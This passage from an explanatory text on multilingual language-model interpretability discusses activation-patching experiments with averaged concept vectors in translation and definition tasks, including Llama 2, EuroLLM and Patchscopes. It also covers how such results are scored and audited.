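For the main test, Dumas and colleagues kept the target prompt and the patching procedure but replaced the vectors from "Buch" with the mean concept vectors from five language pairs. The probability of 书 stayed high when patching started at any layer from 0 to 15, and it was higher than with the single German-to-Italian prompt. The paper plots the probabilities as curves without stating the size of the gain.

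An earlier workshop paper, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), reported only that the average "does not impair" translation, while the later version reports an improvement. H1 predicts only the weaker result, since a shared concept part should survive averaging. To explain the improvement, Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging works like a majority vote. If the model represents a word poorly in one language, the other four can outweigh the error.

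The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual, so the result does not depend on one model or one size. The paper's remaining model, Gemma 2 2B, was used only in the definition experiment. The later study of EuroLLM also inserted averages and examined individual outputs to see what had improved.

### Five prompts from one language pair

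When Dumas and colleagues averaged activations over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples, the probability of 书 did not increase. This suggests that not just any average of five activations works better than a single one, as it might if smoothing out the effects of the particular examples in each prompt were enough.

This shows that the gain doesn't come from averaging itself or from smoothing out the examples. Something about the mixture of languages matters, but the mixture differs from the control in several ways.

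German may simply be a weak source, since the average is compared only with the German prompt. Suppose the model wrote 书 with probability 0.6 when given the vector for "Buch" and 0.8 when given the vector from any of the other four languages. If the averaged vector did only as well as the mean of the five, it would reach 0.76 and beat German without any vote or cancelling of errors. Patching from each of the five languages separately would show whether the average beats the best of them.

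The output languages also differ. All five control prompts ask for Italian, so their average keeps any trace of Italian in the activations, while the main average dilutes it. An average over five input languages with Italian as the only output language would separate the two effects.

Finally, the mixture includes the Chinese word for the concept, which is the answer the patch should produce, while the control does not. The control also cannot show what the languages have in common. Even if the model turned all five words into an English-like representation, averaging over languages could help when averaging over German prompts did not.

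### Averages at the end of the prompt

Sándor moved the averaging to the prompt's last token, where an activation from the later layers carries both the concept and the output language. Averaging there can separate the two, depending on what the averaged prompts have in common.

Averaging activations from prompts that all ask for Italian but concern different concepts should keep the instruction to write Italian and average out the concepts. When Sándor inserted such an average into a French-to-Russian prompt, the model wrote the target prompt's concept in Italian. If the prompts all concern BOOK but ask for different languages, the average should keep BOOK and average out the languages. When Sándor inserted this average, the model wrote the source concept in Russian. Dumas and colleagues could not get this combination of source concept and target language from the end of the prompt with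 a single activation.

Sándor also changed the output language by subtracting the average vector for the current language from the activation and adding the one for another language, rather than overwriting the activation. The same method worked for concepts, and he could change both in one run. It is hard to see how adding two separately estimated vectors could do this if concept and language were inseparable at this position.

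However, the project covers only one model and 123 concepts, and the experiments with inserted averages use only 93 samples. Sándor does not state whether Russian was among the output languages in the concept average. He also looked for a small set of directions that would span all the concept vectors or all the language vectors. He found no clear one, though he expected little from so few samples. The experiments therefore support the view that concept and language can be separated in practice, but they do not show that the two occupy separate parts of the vector space, as they would under the simplest version of H1.

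### The order in factual recall

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used the same kind of patch to study factual recall and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the finding that language comes first. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", France is the subject, "capital of" is the relation and Paris is the object the model must supply. They took the activation at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it into another prompt, one layer at a time. Three kinds of prompt pair show what the activation contains in the middle layers.

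| English source prompt | Target prompt | Answer after the patch | What the vector supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | the relation |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (the official language of France is) | París | the relation, but not yet English |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, in its English spelling | the relation and English, but not yet the object |

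The answer "París" is the most informative because it combines the English prompt's relation with the Spanish prompt's language, so the relation must have reached the last token before the language did. If the language had arrived first, the answer would have been the English word "French". In EuroLLM 9B, patches into Spanish prompts gave answers of the "París" type in 41.7% of examples and of the "French" type in 2.8%. For Russian prompts, the figures were 61.7% and 9.3%. Vietnamese was an exception, at 3.9% and 8.0%. XGLM, another multilingual model, generally behaved like EuroLLM.

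The order in these two models is therefore relation, language, object. Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the translation result, in which the language came first, but both results fit a sequence in which the model identifies the task, then the output language, and then the answer. Both prompts in the translation experiment ask for a translation, so the relation is the same and a patch cannot reveal when it arrives. The object corresponds to the translated concept, and each comes after the language.

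The order in which the relation and the language reach the last token may depend on the architecture. In mT5, which encodes the question with an encoder and generates the answer with a separate decoder, both arrived at about the same layers, and "París"-type answers were rare. Fierro and colleagues point out that mT5's decoder can use the finished encoding of the question at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect the information in stages.

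Two other studies of factual recall find that models put the answer into a particular language near the end of processing. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) finds that models encode facts in a language-independent space through most layers and move to language-specific spaces only in the final ones. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, describe models that recall the answer through a mechanism centred on English and then translate it into the language of the question. These findings are compatible with the model representing the output language early, because representing the language is a separate step from selecting a word in it. In Llama 2 7B, the instruction to write Italian is present from layer 12, but the model can only select "libro" once it has the concept.

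### Matched and shuffled patches

Experiments on whole sentences pose a more direct challenge. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studies sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma 3 4B may translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. Qian and Scherrer took the activation at the last prompt token from the run that produced the good translation and inserted it into the run that produced the bad one, to see what changed. They patched one layer at a time, and only while the model was choosing its first output token.

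Both prompts contain the same sentence, so an improvement could come from the sentence's content or from something that all good translations have in common, such as an instruction to write English. Qian and Scherrer therefore compared a matched patch, from the same sentence, with a shuffled patch, from a different sentence. Where both have the same effect, the vector's contribution cannot be the content. (The exploratory experiment on Llama 2 had a similar safeguard, since its source and target prompts always concerned different concepts.)

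They scored the output with chrF++, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference. For sentence pairs where the good translation was into English, matched patches at layer 15 of Gemma raised the score against the English reference by 8.0 points over the unpatched output, and patches at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. Shuffled patches raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points. The patch had switched the output to English, and it made almost no difference which sentence the activation came from.

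Content appeared one layer later. When both directions had the same output language, so that no switch was possible, the advantage of matched over shuffled patches grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. The result was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with matched patches rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with shuffled patches stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

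In a third stage, the model settled on a particular language other than English. The same order appeared in all three models that Qian and Scherrer tested:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Particular non-English language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The first two stages come in the same order as in Llama 2 7B, but only one layer apart instead of about four. They are least distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, where the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and matched patches already have a small advantage at layer 13. This fits the weaker middle range that Dumas and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

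The third stage does not fit so easily, because in Llama 2 7B a patch could transfer the instruction to write Italian, a particular language other than English, before it could transfer the concept. The choice of Italian may explain this. In Gemma, patches towards well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet took effect at about layers 15 to 17, along with those towards English. The late group consisted mostly of patches towards languages such as Hindi, Chinese and Russian, or between close relatives such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Dumas and colleagues always inserted an activation from a prompt that asked for Italian into one that asked for Chinese. If they had swapped the two prompts, the instruction to write Chinese might have transferred after the concept.

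The evidence for the late stage is also weaker than it looks in the table. Patches towards English changed the output language in 68–94% of cases, but patches from Nynorsk to Swedish did so in at most 12%, and from Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%. Qian and Scherrer supported the layer numbers with the logit lens, which shows the tokens an intermediate activation would yield. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a combined probability of no more than 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. One would expect this if the language were settled late, but also if the instruction to write Russian were present earlier and the model only began to find Russian words at layer 24.

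## Finding out why the translations improve

In Llama 2 and the other models, averaging over several languages made the first token of the right translation more likely than using a single source prompt did. The probabilities don't show which translations changed, or why. For *When Meanings Meet*, the study of EuroLLM, native speakers read the model's output. Some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, or translating a word it had previously copied, rather than from a better ability to translate.

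EuroLLM-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text in European languages. The first of the 26 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) comes from about 48 billion tokens into a training run of 4 trillion, roughly 1% of the way through.

### Scoring whole words

First-token scoring can miss a valid translation that starts with an unexpected token, and it can accept a wrong word that starts with the right token. In the EuroLLM experiment, the model therefore generated five tokens, and the output was cut at the first quotation mark. An answer passed if it began with the expected word or a synonym. This check accepts overlong answers, such as "absence of desire" where the dataset has "absence". Accuracy is the share of the 256 test cases that pass.

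Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how far the two kinds of score can diverge on factual questions in eight models of one to eight billion parameters. When a model did not rank the right first token highest, they edited its final activation to strengthen that token. The models then began with the right token in 82.7–92.5% of cases, but gave a fully correct answer in only 30.5–38.0%. The gap is probably smaller for translated nouns, because they are often only one or two tokens long and because a concept patch remains available while the model writes the rest of the word, whereas this edit applied only to the first token.

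Whole-word accuracy has its own limitation because it misses increases in probability that don't change the answer. If the model already writes 书 (book), raising the probability of 书 from 0.6 to 0.8 does not affect accuracy. The gain Dumas and colleagues measured could therefore include greater confidence in answers that were already right, while a gain in the EuroLLM study requires different answers.

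### The source settings

Suppose the target prompt asks for the English translation of the French "triomphe" (triumph), but the researchers want the model to write "curtain". They compared three sources for the inserted vector with a run without a patch.

| Setting | Prompt or prompts for CURTAIN |
|---|---|
| Many languages | All 42 ordered pairs of Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese, averaged |
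| English to English | "curtain", to be copied as "curtain" |
| Same pair | French "rideau" to English |
| No patch | French "rideau" to English, run normally |

The many-language setting excludes English and the target prompt's own languages, so a target prompt from Spanish into Mandarin leaves only six source languages and 30 pairs. The English copying task provides a strong single source because English dominates the training data. The same-pair setting changes only the concept and the examples in the prompt.

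The target prompts used 24 language pairs, translating from nine languages into English, Mandarin or Russian. The patch covered layer 10 and all later layers. Patches starting anywhere from layer 6 to layer 14 gave similar trends over training, but those starting after about layer 14 no longer inserted the concept reliably.

### What the comparisons showed

For most target pairs, the many-language average was at least as accurate as ordinary translation across the checkpoints. The researchers see this as strong evidence that language-agnostic representations arise early in training.

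The improvement is weaker evidence that averaging improves translation, because the patched model has an easier task. To translate an Estonian word normally, EuroLLM has to understand Estonian, which makes up about 1% of its training data. In the patched run, it receives the concept from seven other languages, including French and Spanish, and only has to express it in English. The results fit this explanation, since the input language of the target prompt mattered much less with the patch than without it. Swahili, the extreme case, is absent from the training data and EuroLLM largely fails to translate it, so a gain on a Swahili prompt provides little information about Swahili.

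When the output language was Mandarin or Russian, patching in the average was no more accurate than having the model translate the English word directly. The average could still bring accuracy for weaker input languages closer to that level, which was the model's best.

The English copying task helps show whether the average did better in the Llama 2 experiments only because German was a weak source. For output in English, vectors from the copying task were the strongest source at first, with the many-language average not far behind, so one good source can do about as well as 42 language pairs. For output in Mandarin or Russian, however, the English vectors did no better than the average and sometimes worse. This surprised the researchers, who expected both languages to be well aligned with English. The vectors may have carried some trace of the instruction to copy, which would not help a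 model write Mandarin.

The researchers also infer from the small gap between the two settings that English-specific representations did not develop long before shared ones.

### The cost of patching

The same-pair setting uses the same prompt for CURTAIN as the run without a patch and differs only in moving the vector for "rideau" into another French-to-English prompt. Accuracy should stay the same if the transfer is clean, but it was equal or lower, with the largest losses for languages with little training data. The researchers conclude that the patch does not entirely overwrite the information from the target prompt.

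Some information about "triomphe" may have moved to later positions before layer 10, and if the word has several tokens, the patch replaces only the last one. Some information about "rideau" may also be missing, because later positions can no longer receive it from the early layers.

Whatever the cause, the patch makes translations worse, and patching in the many-language average presumably does too. Comparing the average with ordinary translation therefore combines the benefit of the new source with the damage from patching. Comparing it with the same-pair patch removes most of that damage from the comparison, although the average still uses several input languages and the same-pair patch uses one. If the average beats only the same-pair patch, it has not improved on ordinary translation and may only have recovered what was lost through patching.

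### Training data and word frequency

English makes up 50% of EuroLLM's data in the first phase of training and 32.5% in the second. French and Spanish make up around 6% each, Mandarin 3–4%, Russian and Polish 2–3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. Ordinary translation accuracy broadly follows these shares. Cantonese is an exception. The model translates it fairly well without having trained on it, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

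Translation improved during the second phase, the last 10% of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The researchers suggest that new parallel data helped because it aligned many languages with one another, whereas the earlier parallel data mostly paired each language with English. But the share of high-quality text also rose from 9% to 34.4% in this phase, and the share of English fell, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the parallel data.

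With the patch, the output language mattered more than the input language. Translations into English improved the most over ordinary translation, followed by Mandarin and then Russian, in line with each language's share of the data. The researchers think this reflects how well each output language connects to the shared representations. Part of the Russian shortfall may come from the scoring, because Russian nouns have many forms and an answer in the wrong form counts as an error.

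Word frequency had a clearer effect on patched translations than on ordinary ones. When the output was English, the model mostly translated the most common words correctly from early checkpoints onwards. It made more mistakes on rarer words and almost never got some of them right. For the rarest concepts, patching into French-to-English and Spanish-to-English prompts produced more errors than ordinary translation did. The researchers' explanation is that EuroLLM already translates French and Spanish well, while its representations of rare concepts are poorly aligned across languages. Averaging poorly aligned vectors can give a worse result than using the single vector the model would have computed from the French or Spanish word. Patching can therefore improve translations overall while making translations of rare words worse.

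### What the native speakers found

One native speaker of each output language labelled the translations produced with the many-language average. The English and Mandarin annotators covered all 256 concepts, and the Russian annotator covered 111. A program identified exact matches, and the annotators sorted the rest.

| Label | Expected word → output |
|---|---|
| Exact match | poverty → poverty |
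| Synonym | outlander → foreigner |
| One grammatical difference | actor → actress |
| Broader term | liquor → drink |
| Narrower term | insect → honeybee |
| Another member of the same category | skirt → dress |
| Untranslated | culture → cultura |
| Related idea | archer → arrow |
| Wrong | aunt → sheep |

Exact matches and synonyms count as correct. Everything between "synonym" and "wrong" counts as partially correct.

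To check consistency, all three annotators labelled the same 120 English outputs. Their agreement was 0.63 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The Mandarin and Russian labels had no such check and rest on one person's judgement.

Partially correct outputs were more common than wrong ones in every language setting, and the share of wrong outputs stayed about the same or fell during training. The model gave broader terms more often than narrower ones, as one might expect if the vector held only a rough version of the concept. Answers from the same category, such as "dress" for "skirt", were fairly common. The researchers suggest that next-word prediction encourages these answers because the two words fit into the same sentences. Grammatical errors made up a larger share in Russian. In the second phase of training, exact matches increased while synonyms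 stayed level, which suggests that the vectors had become more specific.

The researchers conclude that the averages contain information about meaning before the model can turn them into the exact word. Translating "skirt" as "dress" supports this, since a vector without meaning would rarely lead to another garment. But the reported proportions cover only patched translations. Ordinary translation may produce near misses just as often, so the labels do not show that averaging makes the errors milder.

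### Better scores without better translation

The researchers found three revealing cases when they compared patched and ordinary translations into English.

| Word | Ordinary translation | With the average |
|---|---|---|
| avocat (French) | avocado | attorney |
| mañana (Spanish) | morning | tomorrow |
| tour (French) | tour | tower |

The dataset lists "attorney" as the translation of "avocat", so the patch changed an answer scored as wrong into one scored as right, although "avocado" is also a correct translation. "Mañana" likewise means both "morning" and "tomorrow", and a single word in quotation marks doesn't show which meaning is intended. More context may reduce the problem. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which very large language models usually picked the right sense of ambiguous English words in whole sentences.

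The researchers attribute the change to the averaging, which keeps the sense that the languages share. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for LOCK in the five input languages of the Llama 2 experiment. The German "Schloss", the Dutch "slot" and the Russian "замок" can each mean either a lock or a castle. The Spanish "cerradura" and the Chinese "锁" mean only a lock. Suppose that each word's vector has strength 1 for every sense of the word. "Schloss" alone then gives

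$$(\text{LOCK}, \text{CASTLE}) = (1, 1)$$

and the average over the five languages gives

$$\left(\frac{1+1+1+1+1}{5}, \frac{1+1+1+0+0}{5}\right) = (1, 0.6)$$

The German word alone represents both senses equally, while the average represents LOCK more strongly. CASTLE remains in the average because three of the five languages share the ambiguity. If only German had been ambiguous, CASTLE would have fallen to 0.2.

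Sense selection could also explain why averaging over five German prompts did not help Llama 2. All five contain the same German word, so averaging them does not reduce its ambiguity. Dumas and colleagues attribute the gain from mixing languages to removing noise from a shared concept, but removing unwanted senses would produce the same pattern.

In the EuroLLM study, "avocat" has an even simpler explanation. The average for a French-to-English prompt excludes French. The Spanish "abogado" means a lawyer and never an avocado, so a patch from that one word might have been enough to produce "attorney". The same applies to "mañana", since the average for a Spanish-to-English prompt excludes Spanish. The averaging itself makes a difference only when some of the source words are ambiguous too.

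The error with "tour" is different, because the model copied the French word for "tower", which is also an English word with another meaning. It also copied "course", where the dataset's answer was "racing", and "coin", where the answer was "corner". In the patched run, the model has no such word to copy, because the target prompt contains another French word in place of "tour" and the source prompts contain no French. Writing "tower" therefore doesn't show that the model has become less prone to copying.

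Two other studies indicate that copying and translating are partly separate processes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions. It found that some heads copy individual tokens and others copy the meaning of whole words. Translation depends on the heads that copy meaning. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. EuroLLM may therefore have represented TOWER correctly and still written "tour" because token copying had a stronger effect on the output.

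In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed this competition through the early training of a new 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 200 checkpoints and nine languages. When copying peaked, more than half of the model's answers to translation prompts were mistaken copies of either the source word or a word from the examples. After about 11 billion training tokens, the model first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations. Körner and colleagues then halved a set of copy-promoting parameters in the first three layers. The model copied the source word less often, but its translation accuracy changed by less than four percentage points, mainly on words for which copying gives the right answer.

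*When Meanings Meet* gives examples of these shifts but no count, so nobody knows how much of the improvement they explain. The shifts don't undermine the finding that the average is usable, but they do weaken the claim that averaging gives the model a better version of the concept than it normally has.

### Other models and other words

The researchers repeated the tests with English output on two larger models. One of them, Apertus 8B, was trained on text in 1,811 languages. Patching in the many-language average already worked at its first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. But that checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens of training, which may be too late to show how the shared representations formed.

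OLMo-2 7B was trained on a corpus meant to be English, though it probably contained some text in other languages. The many-language average worked in this model too, and its accuracy rose during training. But vectors from the English copying task generally did better, especially early in training, and the gap was much wider than in EuroLLM or Apertus. A model can evidently develop some shared representation with little multilingual text, but more multilingual text seems to make the average more useful.

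All these patching results concern single nouns. Körner and colleagues included verbs, adjectives and adverbs in their translation test and accepted several valid translations for each word, but they did not insert averaged vectors. It is therefore unknown whether averaging works as well for TO RUN or QUICKLY as for CURTAIN. Translating whole sentences would also involve word order and context, which a vector for a single word does not have to represent.

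### Auditing an apparent gain

1. Let the model finish each word. Accept every valid translation of the source word, and record separately whether it matches the intended concept.
2. Compare the results word by word. Suppose ordinary translation gets 150 of 256 words right and the patched run gets 170. The gain of 20 might consist of 35 new successes and 15 new failures.
3. Among the new successes, mark those where the ordinary output was a correct translation in another sense, like "avocado". Also mark those where it was a copy, like "tour". If there are 12 of the first and 8 of the second, they equal the entire net gain.
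4. Patch from the same language pair to measure the cost of the intervention.
5. Patch from each source language separately. If the average does no better than the best of them, the benefit may come from a stronger or less ambiguous source.
6. Compare the result with ordinary translation from the model's strongest input language, to see whether the patch exceeds what the model can already do.
7. Split the new successes and failures by word frequency, because common words can improve while rare ones get worse.

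## Getting the model to define the vector

The translation tests show whether the model can connect an inserted vector to the right word. Dumas and colleagues also had the model write a definition, to find out whether it can state what the word means. They adapted a method from two papers published earlier in 2024. In this method, a researcher inserts an activation into a prompt that invites a description and lets the model continue the text.

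### Prompts that invite a description

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the method. The experimenter saves an activation from a source prompt, then chooses a target prompt and the position and layer at which to insert the activation. Nothing else from the source prompt carries over, so anything the model writes about that prompt must depend on the inserted vector.

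The target prompt controls what kind of information the model writes. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) give a simple example in a Google Research post, also titled *Patchscopes*. Their target prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", sets up a pattern of repetition. They replaced "?" with the activation for "It" from a text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret". The model wrote "Patchscopes", so after four layers the vector already contained what "It" referred to. With a prompt such as "The largest city in x", the model instead gives a fact about what the inserted vector represents. To get a description, Ghandeharioun and colleagues listed names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ended the list with "x", which they replaced with the vector.

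Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used an instruction instead of examples in *SelfIE*. Their prompt was a placeholder repeated five times and the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replaced all five placeholders with the same activation and let Llama 2 70B Chat, which is trained to follow instructions, finish the reply. Smaller models are less reliable with such prompts. When told to choose between two statements, the 70B model gave some other answer in 3.84% of cases and the 7B chat model in 27.17%. A list of examples therefore suits the plain Llama 2 7B better, since that model only continues text.

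The position determines which part of the prompt the vector replaces, and therefore what the model describes. In both papers, that part is a placeholder with no meaning of its own. Dumas and colleagues used an ordinary word.

The layer where the vector is inserted determines how much more processing it receives. Chen and colleagues inserted every activation at layer 3, whichever layer it came from, assuming that the layers represent information similarly enough. They tested other layers on a task where the model had to use an activation to identify the state of an object in a text-based game. Inserting before layer 20 of 80 generally worked better. They suggest that information inserted at a later layer may not reach the end of the prompt in time.

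Another drawback of late insertion is that the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw this when they inserted activations for "Paris Hilton" into Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on the first Llama. Vectors from layers 5 and 6, inserted at the same layers, produced "Socialite and television personality". From layer 7 onwards, the model described the placeholder "x" instead, for example as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". The tokens after "x" could still attend to its original vectors in the layers before the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and they think it may also explain why their descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly became less similar.

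Patching a single layer can also have too little effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used 30 facts about countries and their capitals. Patching the prompt's last token at one layer multiplied the probability of the source prompt's answer by only about 1.07. The researchers then patched the country's name instead, at layer $j$ and every later layer, as Dumas and colleagues had done for translation.

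The verbalizer, the model that writes the description, can differ from the model that supplied the activation. Vicuna 13B generally described activations from Vicuna 7B better than Vicuna 7B did. Dumas and colleagues used the same model for both roles because they wanted to know whether a model can use its own averaged vectors.

### The definition experiment

With BOOK as the source concept and LEMON as the concept to replace, the experiment runs as follows.

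1. Write a definition prompt in the target language. It lists a few words with their definitions and ends with "lemon", whose definition is missing.
2. Build the mean concept vector for BOOK at every layer, as in the translation test.
3. Run the model on the definition prompt. After every layer, overwrite the activation at the last token of "lemon" with the average for that layer.
4. Let the model write the definition.

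The target prompt might look like this. The line for "apple" comes from the paper, and the line for "cloud" is invented in the same style.

```
"apple": "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin"
"cloud": "Mass of tiny water drops in the sky"
"lemon": "
```

In symbols, the patch is

$$h_{p}^{(j)}(T) = m_{\text{BOOK}}^{(j)} \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, L$$

where $p$ is the position of the last token of "lemon" in the target prompt $T$, $m_{\text{BOOK}}^{(j)}$ is the mean concept vector at layer $j$, and $L$ is the number of layers. In the translation test the experimenters varied the first layer of the patch, while here the patch always covers all the layers. The definition experiment therefore gives no information about which layers matter.

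Patching all the layers leaves little room for placeholder contamination. The patch replaces the first layer's output, so the first layer still processes the original token. As in the translation test, the patch also leaves any earlier tokens of the word in place.

### Translation prompts and definition prompts as sources

Dumas and colleagues built the average for BOOK in two ways. One used the translation prompts from the earlier tests, such as a German-to-Italian prompt that stops at "Buch". The other used definition prompts in the source languages, such as an Italian prompt that lists Italian words with Italian definitions and stops at "libro".

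The paper gives a set of "source languages" for each run. In a definition prompt, this is the language of the word that supplies the activation. In a translation prompt, it is the language the prompt asks for, and the word itself is in a separate input language. For Llama 2 7B, the languages were:

| Language of the definition to be written | Words in the definition prompts | Words in the translation prompts | Languages the translation prompts ask for |
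|---|---|---|---|
| English | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Korean | German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Korean |
| Chinese | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Korean | German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian | Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Korean |
| French | Korean, Japanese, Estonian, Finnish | English | Korean, Japanese, Estonian, Finnish |

Comparing the averages from definition prompts and translation prompts helps show what the vector contains. A definition prompt places several definitions before the word, so its vector might include an instruction to write a definition, or some preparation for one. A translation prompt contains no definitions, so if its vectors lead to equally good definitions, the model does not need anything that only a definition prompt could supply.

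Dumas and colleagues report that the two averages performed comparably, and conclude that the model builds similar representations of a concept whether it is translating or defining. The English run supports this better than one might expect, because the two averages have no source words in common. For BOOK, one comes from "libro" (in both Italian and Spanish), "kirja" and "책", the other from "Buch", "boek", "书" and "книга". But equally good definitions do not require similar vectors, since two quite different vectors could each be enough for the model to recognise BOOK.

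The French run has a more serious weakness. All its translation prompts contain the same English word, so the model receives an average of representations from translating "book" into Korean, Japanese, and so on. This average covers several target languages but only one source language. A good French definition is therefore no evidence that the model can use an average over several languages' words, since the concept came only from English. Some runs on other models have the same weakness. For example, the translation prompts for Gemma 2 2B's Estonian definitions use only Hindi words.

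The Chinese run has the same flaw as the translation test, because one of its translation prompts contains "书". The definition prompts avoid both problems because they use words from four languages, none of which is the language the model must answer in. They are the better test of averaging for French and Chinese.

### What the model might write

Suppose the model receives the vector for BOOK in the English prompt that ends with "lemon". The invented outputs below illustrate the main possibilities.

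| Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Printed pages bound together for reading" | The vector supplied BOOK, and the model could describe it |
| "Sour yellow fruit" | LEMON still reached the later tokens |
| "Object found in the home" | The vector supplied only a rough category, or the model guessed from the examples |
| "Pagine stampate e rilegate" (printed and bound pages) | The vector also carried an instruction to write Italian |
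| "libro" | The vector also carried an instruction to translate |

If the model defines LEMON, the patch has failed, but the average may still be usable. Repeating the patch with a vector from a single word would help to locate the problem. If the model then defines BOOK, the problem is in the averaging. If it still defines LEMON, the problem is more likely in the patch.

Vague definitions are the hardest to interpret. *Patchscopes* shows one way they can arise. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B. The model gave the description "Country in the United Kingdom" for layers 1 and 2 and "Country in Europe" for layer 3. It described a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. The early vectors did not yet represent the whole name. Dumas and colleagues insert early vectors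 together with later ones, so a vague definition of BOOK would probably have another cause.

One possible cause is that averaging blurred the concept. In the EuroLLM study, *When Meanings Meet*, the averages sometimes led to broader terms, such as "drink" for "liquor", and a definition could become too broad in the same way. The other possible cause is that the model extracted very little information from the vector. The words in the experiment all stand for things one can draw, so after a few examples "object found in the home" is a reasonable guess for many of them. Because that phrase fits both CHAIR and BOOK, it is weak evidence that the model recognised either concept.

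If the vector comes from translation prompts and the model writes the definition in the wrong language, German would suggest that the vector had kept the language of the word being translated, and Italian that it had kept the language of the expected answer. Averaging should weaken both, since each prompt contributes only a quarter of the total. It cannot weaken English in the French run, because every translation prompt contains an English word, so an English definition there would be unsurprising.

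Even when a model fluently defines the right concept, the definition may come partly from familiar word associations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes this about descriptions generated from inserted activations.

### Why a definition is harder than a translation

In the translation tests, the model had to write at most one word. A definition is longer (the one for "apple" has eight words), and the experimenters insert the vector at only one position. The model can use that position when it generates each new token, but the token also depends on what the model has already written.

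This can make errors grow. If the model had a 95% chance of staying with BOOK at each of twelve tokens, and the chances were independent, it would complete the definition correctly only 54% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent. A definition that begins with "sour" is more likely to continue describing fruit, and one that begins with "printed pages" is more likely to stay with BOOK.

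A good beginning can therefore carry the rest of a definition with little further help from the vector. Chen and colleagues met this problem with descriptions such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might contain the whole statement, or only Mount Everest, with the rest following from the name. To separate the two, they gave each token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

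Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text written so far, and $h$ is the inserted activation. A token's score is its probability with the activation minus its probability without it. Suppose the model defines BOOK as "printed pages bound together". If "printed" has a probability of 0.30 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.29. If "together" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.68 without it, because "pages bound" already suggests it, its score is only 0.02. Most of the evidence that the activation contains BOOK would then come from the first word or two.

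The definition test is also stricter about which meaning of a word counts. According to the notes to the paper's code (Butanium, *llm-lang-agnostic*, 2024), the researchers built the translation dataset by looking up every sense of a word and collecting the words that express any of them. For definitions, they used a single standard concept for each of the 200 English words. The German word "Schloss" means both "lock" and "castle", so a vector for LOCK might also contain CASTLE. In that case, a translation as "castle" could count as correct, but a definition of a castle would not.

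Unlike a translation, a definition also has to mention properties of the thing, such as the fact that books have pages. But those properties need not be in the vector, because the layers after a patch can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. The vector may contain just enough to identify BOOK, and the model may then recall pages and printing as it would for the ordinary word.

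## Scoring the accuracy of the definitions

The definitions the model writes are harder to score than its translations. A Chinese translation of BOOK could be checked by looking for 书, but a concept has many correct definitions. "Printed pages bound together for reading" and "a written work consisting of sheets fastened along one side" both define BOOK but share no words. Dumas and colleagues therefore used a second model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning.

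### The similarity score

The second model, Sentence Transformers' *paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2*, computes a vector for each token in a text and averages them into a single vector, called the text's embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings, even in different languages.

BabelNet supplies the reference definitions, often several for one concept. Let $e(d)$ be the embedding of a generated definition $d$, and let $r_{c,1}$ to $r_{c,n}$ be the reference definitions of concept $c$. With cosine as the measure of similarity, the usual choice for such models, the score is

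$$s(d,c) = \cos\left(e(d),\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(r_{c,i})\right)$$

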